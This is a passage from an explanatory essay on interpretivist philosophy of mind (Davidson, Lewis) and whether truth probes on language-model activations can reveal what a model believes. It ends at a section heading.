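# Interpretivism and the reading of AI beliefs from internal states

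## What is an internal reading of an AI's belief, and why do interpretivists object?

Interpretivism, sometimes called "interpretationism", is the view in the philosophy of mind that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. On this view, a person, an animal or a machine has just those beliefs that the best overall interpretation of its conduct assigns to it. The classic versions come from the American philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, who wrote mostly about human beings, though Dennett also discussed thermostats and chess computers.

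In the 2020s, researchers began to look for language models' beliefs in the models' internal states. They record the numbers that a model computes while it processes a sentence, and infer from them whether the model takes the sentence to be true. An internal reading is a claim about what a system believes, inferred from its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job candidates and then justifies its recommendations. The justification might read well even if race or gender had driven the choice, so an employer would want some way to check it, which an internal reading might provide. An interpretivist will ask what the numbers inside the model have to do with its beliefs.

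### From activations to a probe

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a passage, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. Training runs the model on a great many passages and adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its computations, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

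The model turns input into output through a long series of steps called layers. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms each list separately. Moving information between tokens lets the list for "Orleans" reflect the "New" in front of it. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. It computes new activations for every input, using the same weights each time. A large model has thousands of activations per token at each layer.

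Developers don't build in a way to mark sentences as true or false, but a model can develop one during training. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict text better if it tracks which kind it is processing. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer toy model in which this happens. The model first memorized individual facts, and its activations for true and false statements separated only after longer training. Experiments on full pretrained models fit the same pattern, though the toy model shows only one way the separation could arise.

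A probe is a small separate model trained to find a separation of this kind. To train one, researchers collect simple sentences that are clearly true ("The city of Paris is in France") or clearly false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"). They run each sentence through the language model, record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, and store them with the label "true" or "false". The probe then learns to predict the label from the activations, without access to the sentence itself.

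Herrmann and Levinstein explain the idea with a simplified case in which each sentence yields only two activations, so every sentence is a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the true sentences average (2, 1) and the false ones average (−2, −1). The simplest probe, called a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), subtracts the false average from the true one to get the direction (4, 2). For a new sentence with activations (*a*, *b*), it computes 4*a* + 2*b* and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Positive results land above one half, and the probe classes those sentences as true. A sentence at (1, 2) scores 8 and is classed as true, while one at (−3, 1) scores −10 and is classed as false. The border is the line where 4*a* + 2*b* equals zero, with the "true" side above it and to the right. With thousands of activations the arithmetic is the same, and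 the border is a flat surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. Other probes find the direction by repeated adjustment. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains its probes for 1,000 steps on 70 percent of the sentences and keeps the other 30 percent for checking the result.

Probes of this kind can work surprisingly well on sentences unlike those they were trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained theirs on activations from Meta's Llama-2 models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("*x* is larger than *y*", "*x* is smaller than *y*") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with 97 percent accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this result against a classifier that used only the wording of the sentences, which scored 49 percent, about chance. So the probe had found something in the model's processing that the wording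 does not supply, but it need not be truth. When the training sentences were all of the "larger than" kind, the probe for one of the Llama models got only 7 percent of the "smaller than" sentences right. A score that far below chance requires a real regularity in the activations, one that goes with truth in the "larger than" sentences and with falsehood in the "smaller than" sentences.

### Two pictures of belief

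Philosophers use "belief" for the ordinary attitude of taking something to be true. You believe that you have a head, even when you aren't thinking about it. Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, which are attitudes toward propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and sentences in different languages can express the same one, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. People can also have different attitudes toward the same proposition, as when one person hopes that a distant star hosts intelligent life, another doubts it, and a third fears it.

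Reading an AI's belief requires identifying both a proposition and the system's attitude toward it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know which proposition it represents, the system might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of an inference. In a truth probe, the researcher supplies the proposition by choosing the sentence. The further claim that the probe's output shows belief depends on what belief is.

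According to representationalism, a belief is an inner state that has content and plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the view with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then tells a ten-year-old daughter when a video on molluscs comes on. It is natural to think that Kai stored something that later caused the remark. To be a belief, the stored state must also be available for inference and planning, which is why representationalists speak of a "belief-like role". They take behavior to be evidence of belief in the way that a cough is evidence of an infection. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes the position by comparing having a belief to having a virus. On this view, either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and a sufficiently advanced science of the brain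 could find out which, even if you refused to talk. Representationalists will see a probe as a first attempt at that science, on a subject whose internal numbers can all be inspected.

Interpretivists, by contrast, start from how belief attributions help us make sense of what people do. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions have little in common as bodily movements, but they fall into a pattern once we say that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to get through it. For an interpretivist, having the belief consists in fitting such a pattern, and no separate item in the head has to correspond to it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, compare views of this family to the ordinary understanding of personality traits, on which a person can be extraverted without any single inner state being the extraversion.

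The pattern has to include more than observed behavior. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne describes someone who notices a rabbit on a walk, gives no sign of it, and soon forgets. The walker briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead. Nothing in the walker's actual behavior shows this, but the walker would have told a rabbit hunter met on the path just then. Byrne counts the case against interpretivism because no ordinary observer knows such things about the people observed. Interpretivists usually respond by basing interpretation on total behavior, meaning everything a system does and would do in all relevant circumstances. No one ever observes all of this. Language models are easier to study in this respect than people because a researcher can return a model to the same starting state as often as necessary and try another prompt.

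Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did roughly this without looking at activations. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. For each case they made 16 different requests, some asking for a probability, some asking for a decision and some offering a bet. They assumed that a single number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its answers, estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time; weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretivism is true, but their method is a fair model of how an interpretivist would look for a language model's beliefs.

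### The objection

With the two pictures in place, the interpretivist's complaint about internal readings is short.

1. Total behavior, under its best interpretation, fixes what a system believes.
2. A probe's output depends on an inner state, namely the activations at one place in the network while it processes one sentence.
3. So the output gives the system's belief only if that inner state lines up with what the best interpretation of total behavior assigns.

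The argument is compatible with probes always being right. Activations help to produce everything a model writes, so they are probably related to the beliefs that explain its writing. But the condition in step 3 still needs checking, and a probe's score on labelled sentences doesn't show whether it holds, because the labels record what is true, or what the researchers think is true. If a model has learned a common error, a probe that matches the labels perfectly will misreport what the model believes.

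Suppose a probe gives a very low score to "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The same model names Canberra whenever it is asked for the capital, corrects users who write Sydney, and sends a delegation to Canberra when asked to plan the group's visit to the Australian parliament. An interpretivist concludes that the model believes the capital is Canberra and that the probe is measuring something other than belief. In this view, internal readings are behaviorally answerable, meaning that whoever makes one must correct it if it conflicts with the best interpretation of the model's total behavior.

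Most representationalists would distrust that probe as well. They require a belief to play a belief-like role, and a state that doesn't affect answers, corrections or travel plans hardly does that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which treats representationalism with some sympathy, raises the same worry about internal representations that don't stably guide behavior from one prompt to another. The two camps disagree about whether a discovery about the model's internal states could show that its behavior was misleading. A representationalist can imagine learning that the state does contribute to the model's reasoning but that some later process overrides it before any text comes out, so the behavior misled us about what the model believed. For an interpretivist who accepts step 1 as it stands, the model's behavior can't mislead us about its beliefs once we have all of it, including what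 the model would do in every relevant circumstance.

### What makes a belief, and what is evidence of one

Interpretivists can accept probes as evidence of what a model believes. Their objection concerns what makes it true that a system believes something, which is a different question from what gives us reason to think so. A ring is good evidence that two people are married, but a legal act makes them married. In the same way, an interpretivist can hold that behavior constitutes belief and still treat a probe as a clue to how the model would behave in untested situations. Conversely, the fact that we learn about other people's beliefs by watching and listening to them doesn't show that their beliefs consist in what we watch and hear.

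Radical interpretation is the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks "how do the facts determine these facts?" and writes that he does not want to know how anyone could carry out the task in real life. Herrmann and Levinstein address the practical question. They recommend looking inside language models because the behavioral evidence is limited (a model can be offered a bet but can't collect the winnings), while access to the internals is complete. They grant that many accounts of belief do not require an inner representation of truth. Their argument is about evidence, and an interpretivist could accept all of it, though Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behavior provides more evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein allowed.

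Some philosophers would treat interpretivism itself as a claim about evidence for belief. Byrne uses the word only for the thesis that we can know, without investigation, that a subject believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would judge that the subject believes it. He denies that this is a thesis about what belief consists in, and he does not count Lewis as an interpretivist. The objection to probes needs the stronger, constitutive claim. If we knew only that an ideal interpreter would always get the beliefs right, the reason might be that behavior is a perfect guide to an inner state, and a good enough probe could then detect that state directly.

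Even philosophers who accept the constitutive claim do not all accept step 1, because the three founders disagree about which facts the interpreter may use. As Chalmers notes, Davidson's interpreter works only from behavior, whereas Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about the subject, including those inside the head. Dennett's interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that best predict what the subject will do.

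## How does Davidson's interpreter work out what someone believes?

Davidson's interpreter works only from what a stranger says and does, and the surroundings. Davidson described the procedure in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), which Lewis answered in a paper of the same title, and in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974). Davidson's most important argument for probes is in *Mental Events* (1970), which holds that no strict law can connect a physical state of the brain with a belief.

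The set-up comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by noting when its speakers accept or reject a sentence. For example, they accept "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Quine called this radical translation, and concluded that several conflicting translations could fit all the evidence equally well.

### Sentences held true

According to Ellis in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter starts from the speaker's utterances, the circumstances in which they occur, and one attitude that Davidson thinks an interpreter can detect early on, holding a sentence true. You can often tell that someone accepts a sentence, from a nod for instance, without knowing what it means. The interpreter can't start from what the speaker believes, because finding that out in any detail requires understanding the speaker's words.

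Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, while it is raining where Kurt is. On Monday the same thing happens in another downpour, and on Tuesday, a dry day, Kurt rejects the sentence. Observations like these support the statement that "Es regnet" is true for Kurt at a time *t* if and only if it is raining near Kurt at *t*. The general form is:

*s* is true for speaker *x* at time *t* if and only if *p*.

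Here *s* names one of the speaker's sentences, and the interpreter replaces *p* with a sentence of their own. The interpreter needs a theory that yields a statement of this form for every sentence the speaker could utter. There is no end to these sentences, so a list won't do. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown, for formal languages, how a finite set of clauses about words and ways of combining them can generate all the required statements, and Davidson adapted the technique to the languages people speak. One clause covers "regnet" and another covers "nicht" ("not"), and together they determine when "Es regnet nicht" is true. Since each clause contributes to many sentences, a mistake about one word tends to show up in several of them.

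### The ketch and the yawl

The rain example works because we assumed that Kurt knew it was raining. Without an assumption like that, different combinations of meaning and belief can explain the same remark. In Davidson's best-known example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may use "yawl" as you do and mistakenly believe the boat is one, or may see where the mast is and use "yawl" for boats of that kind. If your companion has good eyes and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. You could test it by pointing out a real yawl or asking where the small mast stands, but you would have to interpret the answer too.

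A speaker holds a sentence true because of both what they mean by it and what they believe. Davidson calls this attitude a vector of meaning and belief. An interpreter who knows either one can work out the other, but a radical interpreter knows neither.

Davidson borrowed his solution from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had met a similar problem in the theory of choice. Someone who turns down a bet on a horse may doubt that the horse will win or may not want the prize. Ramsey separated the two factors by fixing a probability first. Suppose a person prefers prize A to prize B and is offered two gambles on an event that doesn't matter to them in itself. One gives A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, and the other swaps the prizes. If the person is indifferent between the gambles, they must think the event as likely as not. Ramsey could then use that probability to measure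 how much the person wanted other things.

To work out what a speaker's sentences mean, Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what the interpreter believes about things in plain view, such as rain, rabbits and boats, and reasons in broadly the same way. The interpreter keeps this assumption, called the principle of charity, until there is evidence against it. The interpreter begins with sentences that the speaker accepts or rejects depending on visible events, then uses their meanings to help interpret sentences about things further off. At some point, assuming agreement will make the speaker look foolish or the theory of meaning absurdly complicated, and the interpreter will do better to attribute a mistake. Mistakes with an obvious explanation, such as poor light, count little against an interpretation.

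Charity is a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness. The interpreter cannot begin without it, since any sentence can mean anything if the speaker's beliefs may be anything. Davidson also argues that error itself makes sense only against a background of true belief. To be wrong about whether that boat is a yawl, your companion has to be right about a good deal, including that there is a boat, that it is on the water and that it has masts. Without enough of these true beliefs, there is no reason to say that the mistake concerns a yawl. Davidson admits that the standard of what is true and reasonable is the interpreter's own, because an interpreter has no other.

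The essays in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) include a later version of the method that starts from even less evidence. The interpreter knows only which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. Davidson borrowed a rule from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. It says that the value a person puts on a sentence and the value they put on its negation, each weighted by its probability, add up to the value of a tautology, such as "Either it will rain or it won't". A tautology gives no new information, so its value can be set at 0. Suppose the interpreter works out from the speaker's preferences that a sentence has a value of 6 and its negation a value of −2. If *P* is the speaker's degree of belief in the sentence, then 6*P* − 2(1 − *P*) = 0, and *P* is 0.25. The interpreter now knows how confident the speaker is in the sentence without knowing what it means. If that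 confidence jumps whenever rain begins, the sentence may be about rain.

Davidson acknowledges that nobody interprets a neighbor this way. He means the construction as an informal proof that the evidence could be enough for interpretation. Smolin and Wilder estimated language models' degrees of belief in a similar way, with the large difference that they took for granted that the models' English means what ours does.

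### One belief needs many others

Davidson uses behavior as evidence of belief, but he rejects behaviorism, which defines belief in terms of behavior. He gives the example of defining the belief that there is life on Mars as answering "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" The definition fails for people who don't understand English, so we add that the person must understand it. It fails for someone who makes the sound by accident, so we add that the answer must be intentional. It also fails for someone who mishears the question. Each repair uses another mental notion, and Davidson sees no reason to expect the repairs to end.

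Davidson is a holist about belief, so his interpreter cannot identify beliefs one at a time. Beliefs lead to behavior only in combination with other beliefs and with desires, so no stretch of behavior corresponds to a single belief. Davidson adds that a belief's content depends on its place in the pattern. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure that a person believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and a remark of theirs seems to express the belief that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood the remark. People do contradict themselves, but a person who failed to draw any of these simple consequences would not have beliefs about east and west at all.

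### Why no law leads from brain states to beliefs

Davidson thinks there can be no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, linking brain states to beliefs. An example would be a law that whenever a brain is in state B, described in purely physical terms, its owner believes that it is raining. Davidson approaches the point through the measurement of length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Obeying this rule is part of what it is to have a length. If our measurements showed the third rod to be longer than the first, we might suspect the measuring procedure or decide that the rods bent as we moved them. We would not record three lengths, because no three numbers fit those measurements.

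Rationality plays the corresponding part for belief. An interpreter who assigns a belief has to make it cohere with the person's other beliefs, desires and actions. A physicist who assigns a state to the same person's brain uses a different source of evidence, and has to make that state cohere with other physical states and with physical law, whether or not the person's thoughts make sense.

Suppose state B has accompanied the belief that it is raining in every case so far. Then B occurs in a person who is watering the garden, has left the laundry out, and is telling a friend on the phone how sunny it is. If a strict law linked B to the belief, we would have to say that this person believes it is raining. But interpreters must stay ready to revise any attribution as evidence comes in, and here the evidence strongly suggests that the person doesn't believe it. In Davidson's view, someone who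 still insists on the law has changed the subject from belief to B. The argument doesn't rest on indeterminacy, the possibility that several interpretations fit equally well. Davidson says we could deal with indeterminacy by picking one interpretation and keeping it, but we would have to choose it in the light of all possible evidence, which nobody can do.

Davidson still holds that beliefs are part of the physical world. Mental events cause physical ones, as when a decision moves an arm, and he assumes that a strict law covers every case of cause and effect. If no strict law mentions decisions, the law that covers this case must be physical, so the decision must also have a physical description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, named after Davidson's term for this position, notes that the position covers propositional attitudes but not pains and tickles. Davidson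 also accepts that two events can't differ mentally if they are alike in every physical respect. On this view, if a language model has beliefs, they are physical states, so a researcher isn't making a mistake by looking for them among physical states such as the model's activations.

Davidson denies that physical vocabulary sorts mental events properly. He imagines counting sheep to fall asleep while the occasional goat slips in. Too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", he can still number the animals and record that 3, 9, 10 and 11 belong together. The list is accurate, but it doesn't help him classify animal 13.

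### A thousand successes and one failure

Truth probes pose some difficulty for that picture, because they do go on to animal 13 and usually get it right. Suppose a researcher tests a very good probe on 1,000 sentences, and each time its score agrees with what a careful interpreter concludes from questioning the model and watching it work. The probe then gives a score of 0.98 to the next sentence, "Penicillin is safe for people who are allergic to it". Meanwhile, the model is helping to run a clinic, where it asks every patient about penicillin allergy, suggests a different antibiotic to those who have one, explains what anaphylaxis is, and flags a colleague's prescription as dangerous.

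Rejecting the score means discarding only one data point, whereas taking it at face value means reinterpreting the rest of the evidence. We might suppose that the model means something else by "allergic", or that it wants to keep patients from a drug it thinks harmless. Both explanations conflict with its other behavior, since it uses "allergic" normally about peanuts and shows no sign elsewhere of wanting to harm anyone. Davidson gives no formula for comparing interpretations, but rejecting the score is clearly better here.

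The thousand successes don't change this, because the researcher counted a score as right when it agreed with the interpretation. That record is a reason to trust the probe in cases nobody has interpreted, but it doesn't justify using the probe to overrule an interpretation. The researcher could add a condition, for example that the probe's scores count only when the model draws on the state in reasoning about the topic. But "reasoning about the topic" is itself a mental description, and the definition of belief in life on Mars ran into the same difficulty.

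A representationalist has a good reply to this. People once identified acids by their sour taste, but chemists stopped relying on taste once they found out what acids have in common, since a substance can be an acid without tasting sour. Interpretation could likewise be an initial test for belief, good enough to get the science started and open to correction later. Davidson answers that dropping the requirement of rationality would change the subject from belief to something else, whereas chemists who dropped sourness were still talking about acids. But he concedes that there is no clear line between changing the subject and saying something new about the same one. His argument depends on the conviction that rationality is essential to belief, which a representationalist can reasonably not share.

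Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, attacks the same premise on different grounds. Davidson calls rationality a "constitutive ideal" of belief. Jackman argues that this phrase covers radically different claims, that Davidson's case is plausible only while we confuse two of them, and that no consistent reading yields the conclusion.

### Strict laws and rules of thumb

Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it rules out only strict laws connecting the mental and the physical. McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, separates strict laws, which hold always and everywhere, from generalizations that are merely probable or hold other things being equal. In *Mental Events*, Davidson says that when a kind of mental event has usually accompanied a kind of physical event, this is often a good reason to expect it to do so again. For example, we know a great deal about how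 various drugs affect thought and attention, and Davidson thinks it would be foolish not to expect brain science to explain with growing precision why we think and act as we do. The nineteenth-century physicist Gustav Fechner found a rough formula for sensation, on which the felt strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. That is why a tenfold increase in the power of a sound always adds 10 decibels, and why each such step sounds roughly equal. Sensations are not beliefs, so Fechner's law doesn't show that a formula for belief is possible, but Davidson didn't object to measuring the mind.

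Davidson distinguishes generalizations by how they can be improved. Homonomic ones can be made more precise in their own vocabulary. For example, "Water boils at 100 degrees" has exceptions on mountains, and we remove them by adding a condition about air pressure, which is also a concept from physics. Heteronomic ones may give us reason to think that some precise law is at work, but stating it would take a different vocabulary. Davidson supposes that most practical knowledge is heteronomic, and most of science too.

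On this account a probe is a heteronomic rule of thumb, and Davidson sets no limit on how reliable it can become. If a probe classified a thousand sentences without error, we could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on sentences from the same source was below about 0.3 percent. A probe that good will often be a better guide to what a model believes than a few lines of the model's output. Its reliability may not carry over to sentences from other sources, as happened when the probe trained only on "larger than" comparisons was tested on "smaller than" ones. According to Davidson's argument, refining a probe in terms of activations alone could never make it the final authority on what the model believes.

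### Davidson on computers

In *Turing's Test*, a 1990 essay reprinted in the same collection, Davidson asks whether a machine could have beliefs. Alan Turing had proposed to settle whether a computer thinks by letting someone question it through a terminal and seeing whether they can tell it from a person. Davidson agrees with Turing that the material doesn't matter, and writes that learning that a friend was made of silicon would not change his verdict that the friend was a person. He also agrees that the only test of thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the subject. He objects that Turing's interpreter sees too little. Typed answers may be perfect English, but they don't show what connects the words to things. A programmer may have supplied the connections, in which case the words have a meaning but the machine means nothing by them. The interpreter has to see the machine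 respond to objects that both of them can observe.

Davidson also holds that thought requires a history of causal contact with the world, not just present responses to it, though he admits that it is unclear exactly what kind. He imagines a computer whose sensors and program make it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If the computer has never encountered a dog before, he says, it can't mean *dog* by the word.

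A companion essay from the same year, *Representation and Interpretation*, comes closer to the question of probes. A computer can display the information that a certain flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. Davidson argues that it doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. The information is represented in the system, but we can't say that the system has it. Reading the program wouldn't help either, because a program consists of formal operations on symbols, and what a symbol represents for the designer may differ from what it represents for the machine, if it represents anything for the machine.

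Present-day language models meet part of this challenge. They can explain what a flight is and name the day after Tuesday, and a probe that detects a model's representation of a fact has found it among many connected ones. It is harder to say whether they meet the demand for a history. A model trained only on text has learned about dogs from people who have met them. Davidson was writing about hand-written programs and doesn't say whether this indirect contact is enough. Looking further inside the model would not settle the question, because on Davidson's view anything missing would lie outside the model.

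### Does the method show what belief is?

Scholars disagree about how much the interpreter's predicament can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig's work as largely negative about the cogency of Davidson's arguments. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the radical interpreter can't reach the goal because the permitted data are too limited.

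Ellis raises a different difficulty, which remains even if the interpreter succeeds. Davidson wrote in 1973 that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but he later gave this up. Without that claim, it is unclear why the problems of a linguist without a dictionary should tell us anything about belief in general. If interpreters can succeed only with speakers who are largely rational and largely right, then everyone who can be interpreted is like that, but thinkers whom nobody could interpret might not be. Similarly, a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair does.

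To close the gap, Davidson needs the further premise that for every thinker, some possible interpreter could work out the thinker's beliefs from their total behavior. Davidson plainly accepted this premise, writing that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn". Ellis finds Davidson's support for it circular. Davidson says that meaning is public and that belief depends on meaning, but this covers only creatures with a language, and his arguments that only such creatures can think depend in turn on what an interpreter would have to assume. Ellis offers a possible counterexample in a person whose overriding aim in life, worth dying for, is to keep everyone else from finding out what they think.

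Ellis claims only that the premise needs support from somewhere other than radical interpretation, not that it is false. If it is true, and Davidson is right about what interpreters need, then all thinkers are largely rational, and a probe result that breaks the pattern is suspect in any of them. Even then, Ellis points out, it wouldn't follow that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner objects could accept everything Davidson says about interpreters and still hold that the interpreter is discovering which objects are there, by the only method available from outside.

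## What changes when Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts?

Lewis gives his interpreter far more to work with than Davidson did. The interpreter starts with every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of each particle in his body, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The interpreter knows nothing at first about Karl's mind or language, and must work out Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed both in our language and in Karl's, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis's example of Karl's language is "ownsnay isyay itewhay", Pig Latin for "Snow is white". We might know that Karl would use those words to express a belief without knowing that the belief is about snow.

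Lewis assumes that if anything settles what Karl believes, the physical facts do. Two people alike in every physical respect, including their histories, could not differ in their beliefs.

### Six constraints

An interpreter needs rules for getting from physical facts to beliefs. Lewis takes them from our shared, common-sense knowledge of how belief, desire, meaning and action normally fit together. He thinks this knowledge also defines the words "belief", "desire" and "meaning", so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if it more or less conforms to the principles below. Lewis had human beings in mind, but we can ask what each principle would require of a language model.

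Under Lewis's principle of charity, Karl should have the beliefs we would have had in his place, including any mistakes his evidence would have led us to make. Lewis suggests a test. A single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence, and roughly to Karl's beliefs from his. Likewise, a single set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. The match is only rough because upbringing changes how people learn and what they like. Some learn to beware of hasty generalizations, and some learn to like raw eel. A language model's evidence presumably includes the text it trained on. If most of that text gave the wrong date for a battle, the interpreter should expect the model to believe the wrong date. But it is hard to separate a model's evidence from its upbringing, because the training that supplies the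 evidence also shapes how the model learns from it.

The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis describes what Karl does as physical movements of his body, so a certain motion of the fingers counts as behavior but signing a check does not. Karl's action at a given time should have the highest expected utility of those open to him. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes to him, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth −1 to Karl and getting soaked is worth −4. If his degree of belief in rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −4*p*, so he should take it if *p* is more than a quarter. A language model's nearest equivalent to a bodily movement is producing a token. Programs often pick the next token partly at random,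 so an interpreter would do better to look for reasons behind the model's probabilities than behind each token.

Truthfulness connects attitudes with meanings. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to shout it unless there is a lion, and should believe there is one when he hears the shout. He should also think that the people he talks to have similar desires and react the same way. A model that has only learned to continue text has no obvious desire to tell the truth. In reply to a related worry, Chalmers says that developers usually add a stage of training that rewards true answers, and that predicting text well may require mostly true beliefs.

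Generativity requires a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones, that gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences. Davidson used Tarski's technique for this. For a model that writes English, an interpreter could start from the grammar and dictionary we already have.

According to the manifestation principle, the sentences Karl could be made to utter should normally express his strong beliefs, unless he has a special reason to deceive or keep a secret. Almost anyone can get a language model to write almost any sentence, by asking for, say, a story or a list of common mistakes, so an interpreter would need to say which requests count as normal.

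Finally, the triangle principle requires Karl's degree of belief in a proposition to be the same whether we express it in his language or ours. Suppose a model affirms a date in English and denies it in Swahili. Its interpreter has to decide whether the Swahili sentence means something different to the model or whether the model has no settled belief about the date.

Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that the speaker holds true. Lewis prefers to start from everything Karl does, treating speech as just one kind of behavior, and to look for meanings only after settling his beliefs and desires. He expects no interpretation to satisfy all the constraints perfectly, and different compromises may be equally good. But he refuses to believe that two very different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. If someone proved otherwise, he writes, that would show that we had not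 yet found all the constraints.

### How much work do the inner facts do?

Lewis's interpreter knows the state of every neuron in Karl, the person being interpreted, but none of the six constraints on interpretation refers to neurons. Charity uses Karl's history, rationalization uses his movements, and manifestation uses what he could be made to say. The other three constraints concern Karl's language and how it connects with his attitudes.

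Neurons still matter because they help determine what Karl would do in situations he never meets. But an interpreter who already had his history and a complete list of his responses would not need to know about his neurons. Similarly, a language model's weights fix the probability of every possible reply to every prompt, so an interpreter following the 1974 paper could treat them as a compact record of the model's total behavior. A probe would be a quick way of finding out something about that behavior.

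Lewis's original rationalization principle even leaves out some of the behavior that matters. Elliott (2023) points out in *Radical Misinterpretation* that it covers what Karl does but ignores what he would do if his evidence were different. Karl might be afraid of clowns all his life and never meet one. Lewis later repaired this with a principle that starts with Karl's basic values and the degrees of belief he would have before any evidence. These fit Karl if any evidence he might receive would put him in a state that causes the best behavior according to those values and those degrees of belief, updated on that evidence. Suppose Karl hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella. He may trust forecasts, or he may expect rain every day, and we can tell which only by asking what he would do after a forecast of sunshine.

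Many interpretations will still fit all these possible responses, because nearly any action makes sense given strange enough desires. So Lewis adds presumptions about what people can want and expect. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible.

### Belief as the occupant of a role

Inner states have a bigger part in Lewis's general theory of mind. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, starts from folk psychology, the largely tacit understanding that lets ordinary people predict one another. We know, for instance, that seeing rain usually makes people believe it is raining, and that this belief makes those who want to stay dry look for shelter. This gives each mental state a typical causal role, a pattern of causes and effects. Since beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires, Lewis defines all the mental terms together, by the whole network of causes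 and effects that connects them. He then argues as follows, for any mental state M:

1. M is whatever state typically occupies the M-role. (This is what the word for M means.)
2. Physical state P typically occupies the M-role. (This is a scientific discovery.)
3. So M is P.

Lewis expects P to be a pattern of neural activity in human beings. But he writes that there may be space aliens, and may soon be artificial intelligences, in which very different states play the same roles.

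The word "typically" allows a state to be a belief even in a person where it no longer does what beliefs do. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in machines of this type. Suppose a fault in one machine gives the state unusual effects. If we looked at this machine alone, we would have no reason to connect the state with the number, but we would still say that the number was in register 17. Similarly, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include the belief.

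This gives an internal reading more authority than Davidson could allow. In the clinic example, the model had a high probe score for the sentence that penicillin is safe for people who are allergic to it. Suppose researchers had shown that the state behind such scores plays the role of belief in almost all the model's other work, arising when the model meets evidence for a claim and shaping its answers and plans. Lewis could then say that the model had the belief about penicillin, although its behavior at the clinic didn't fit. He couldn't say this if such failures were common, because a state that usually fails to play the role isn't its typical occupant. Even a thousand agreements between a probe and an interpreter wouldn't establish the role, since they would show only that the state accompanies the belief, not that it plays any part of the belief's role.

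The answer also depends on which kind we assign the model to. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so no copy stands out the way the faulty calculator does. But Lewis's kind for Karl includes Karl at other times and as he might have been in other circumstances. Lewis adds that the kind might contain nobody else if human brains turned out to differ enough. Similarly, we could treat all the runs of one model as a kind, and an odd run could then be the exception.

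### A map or a list of sentences

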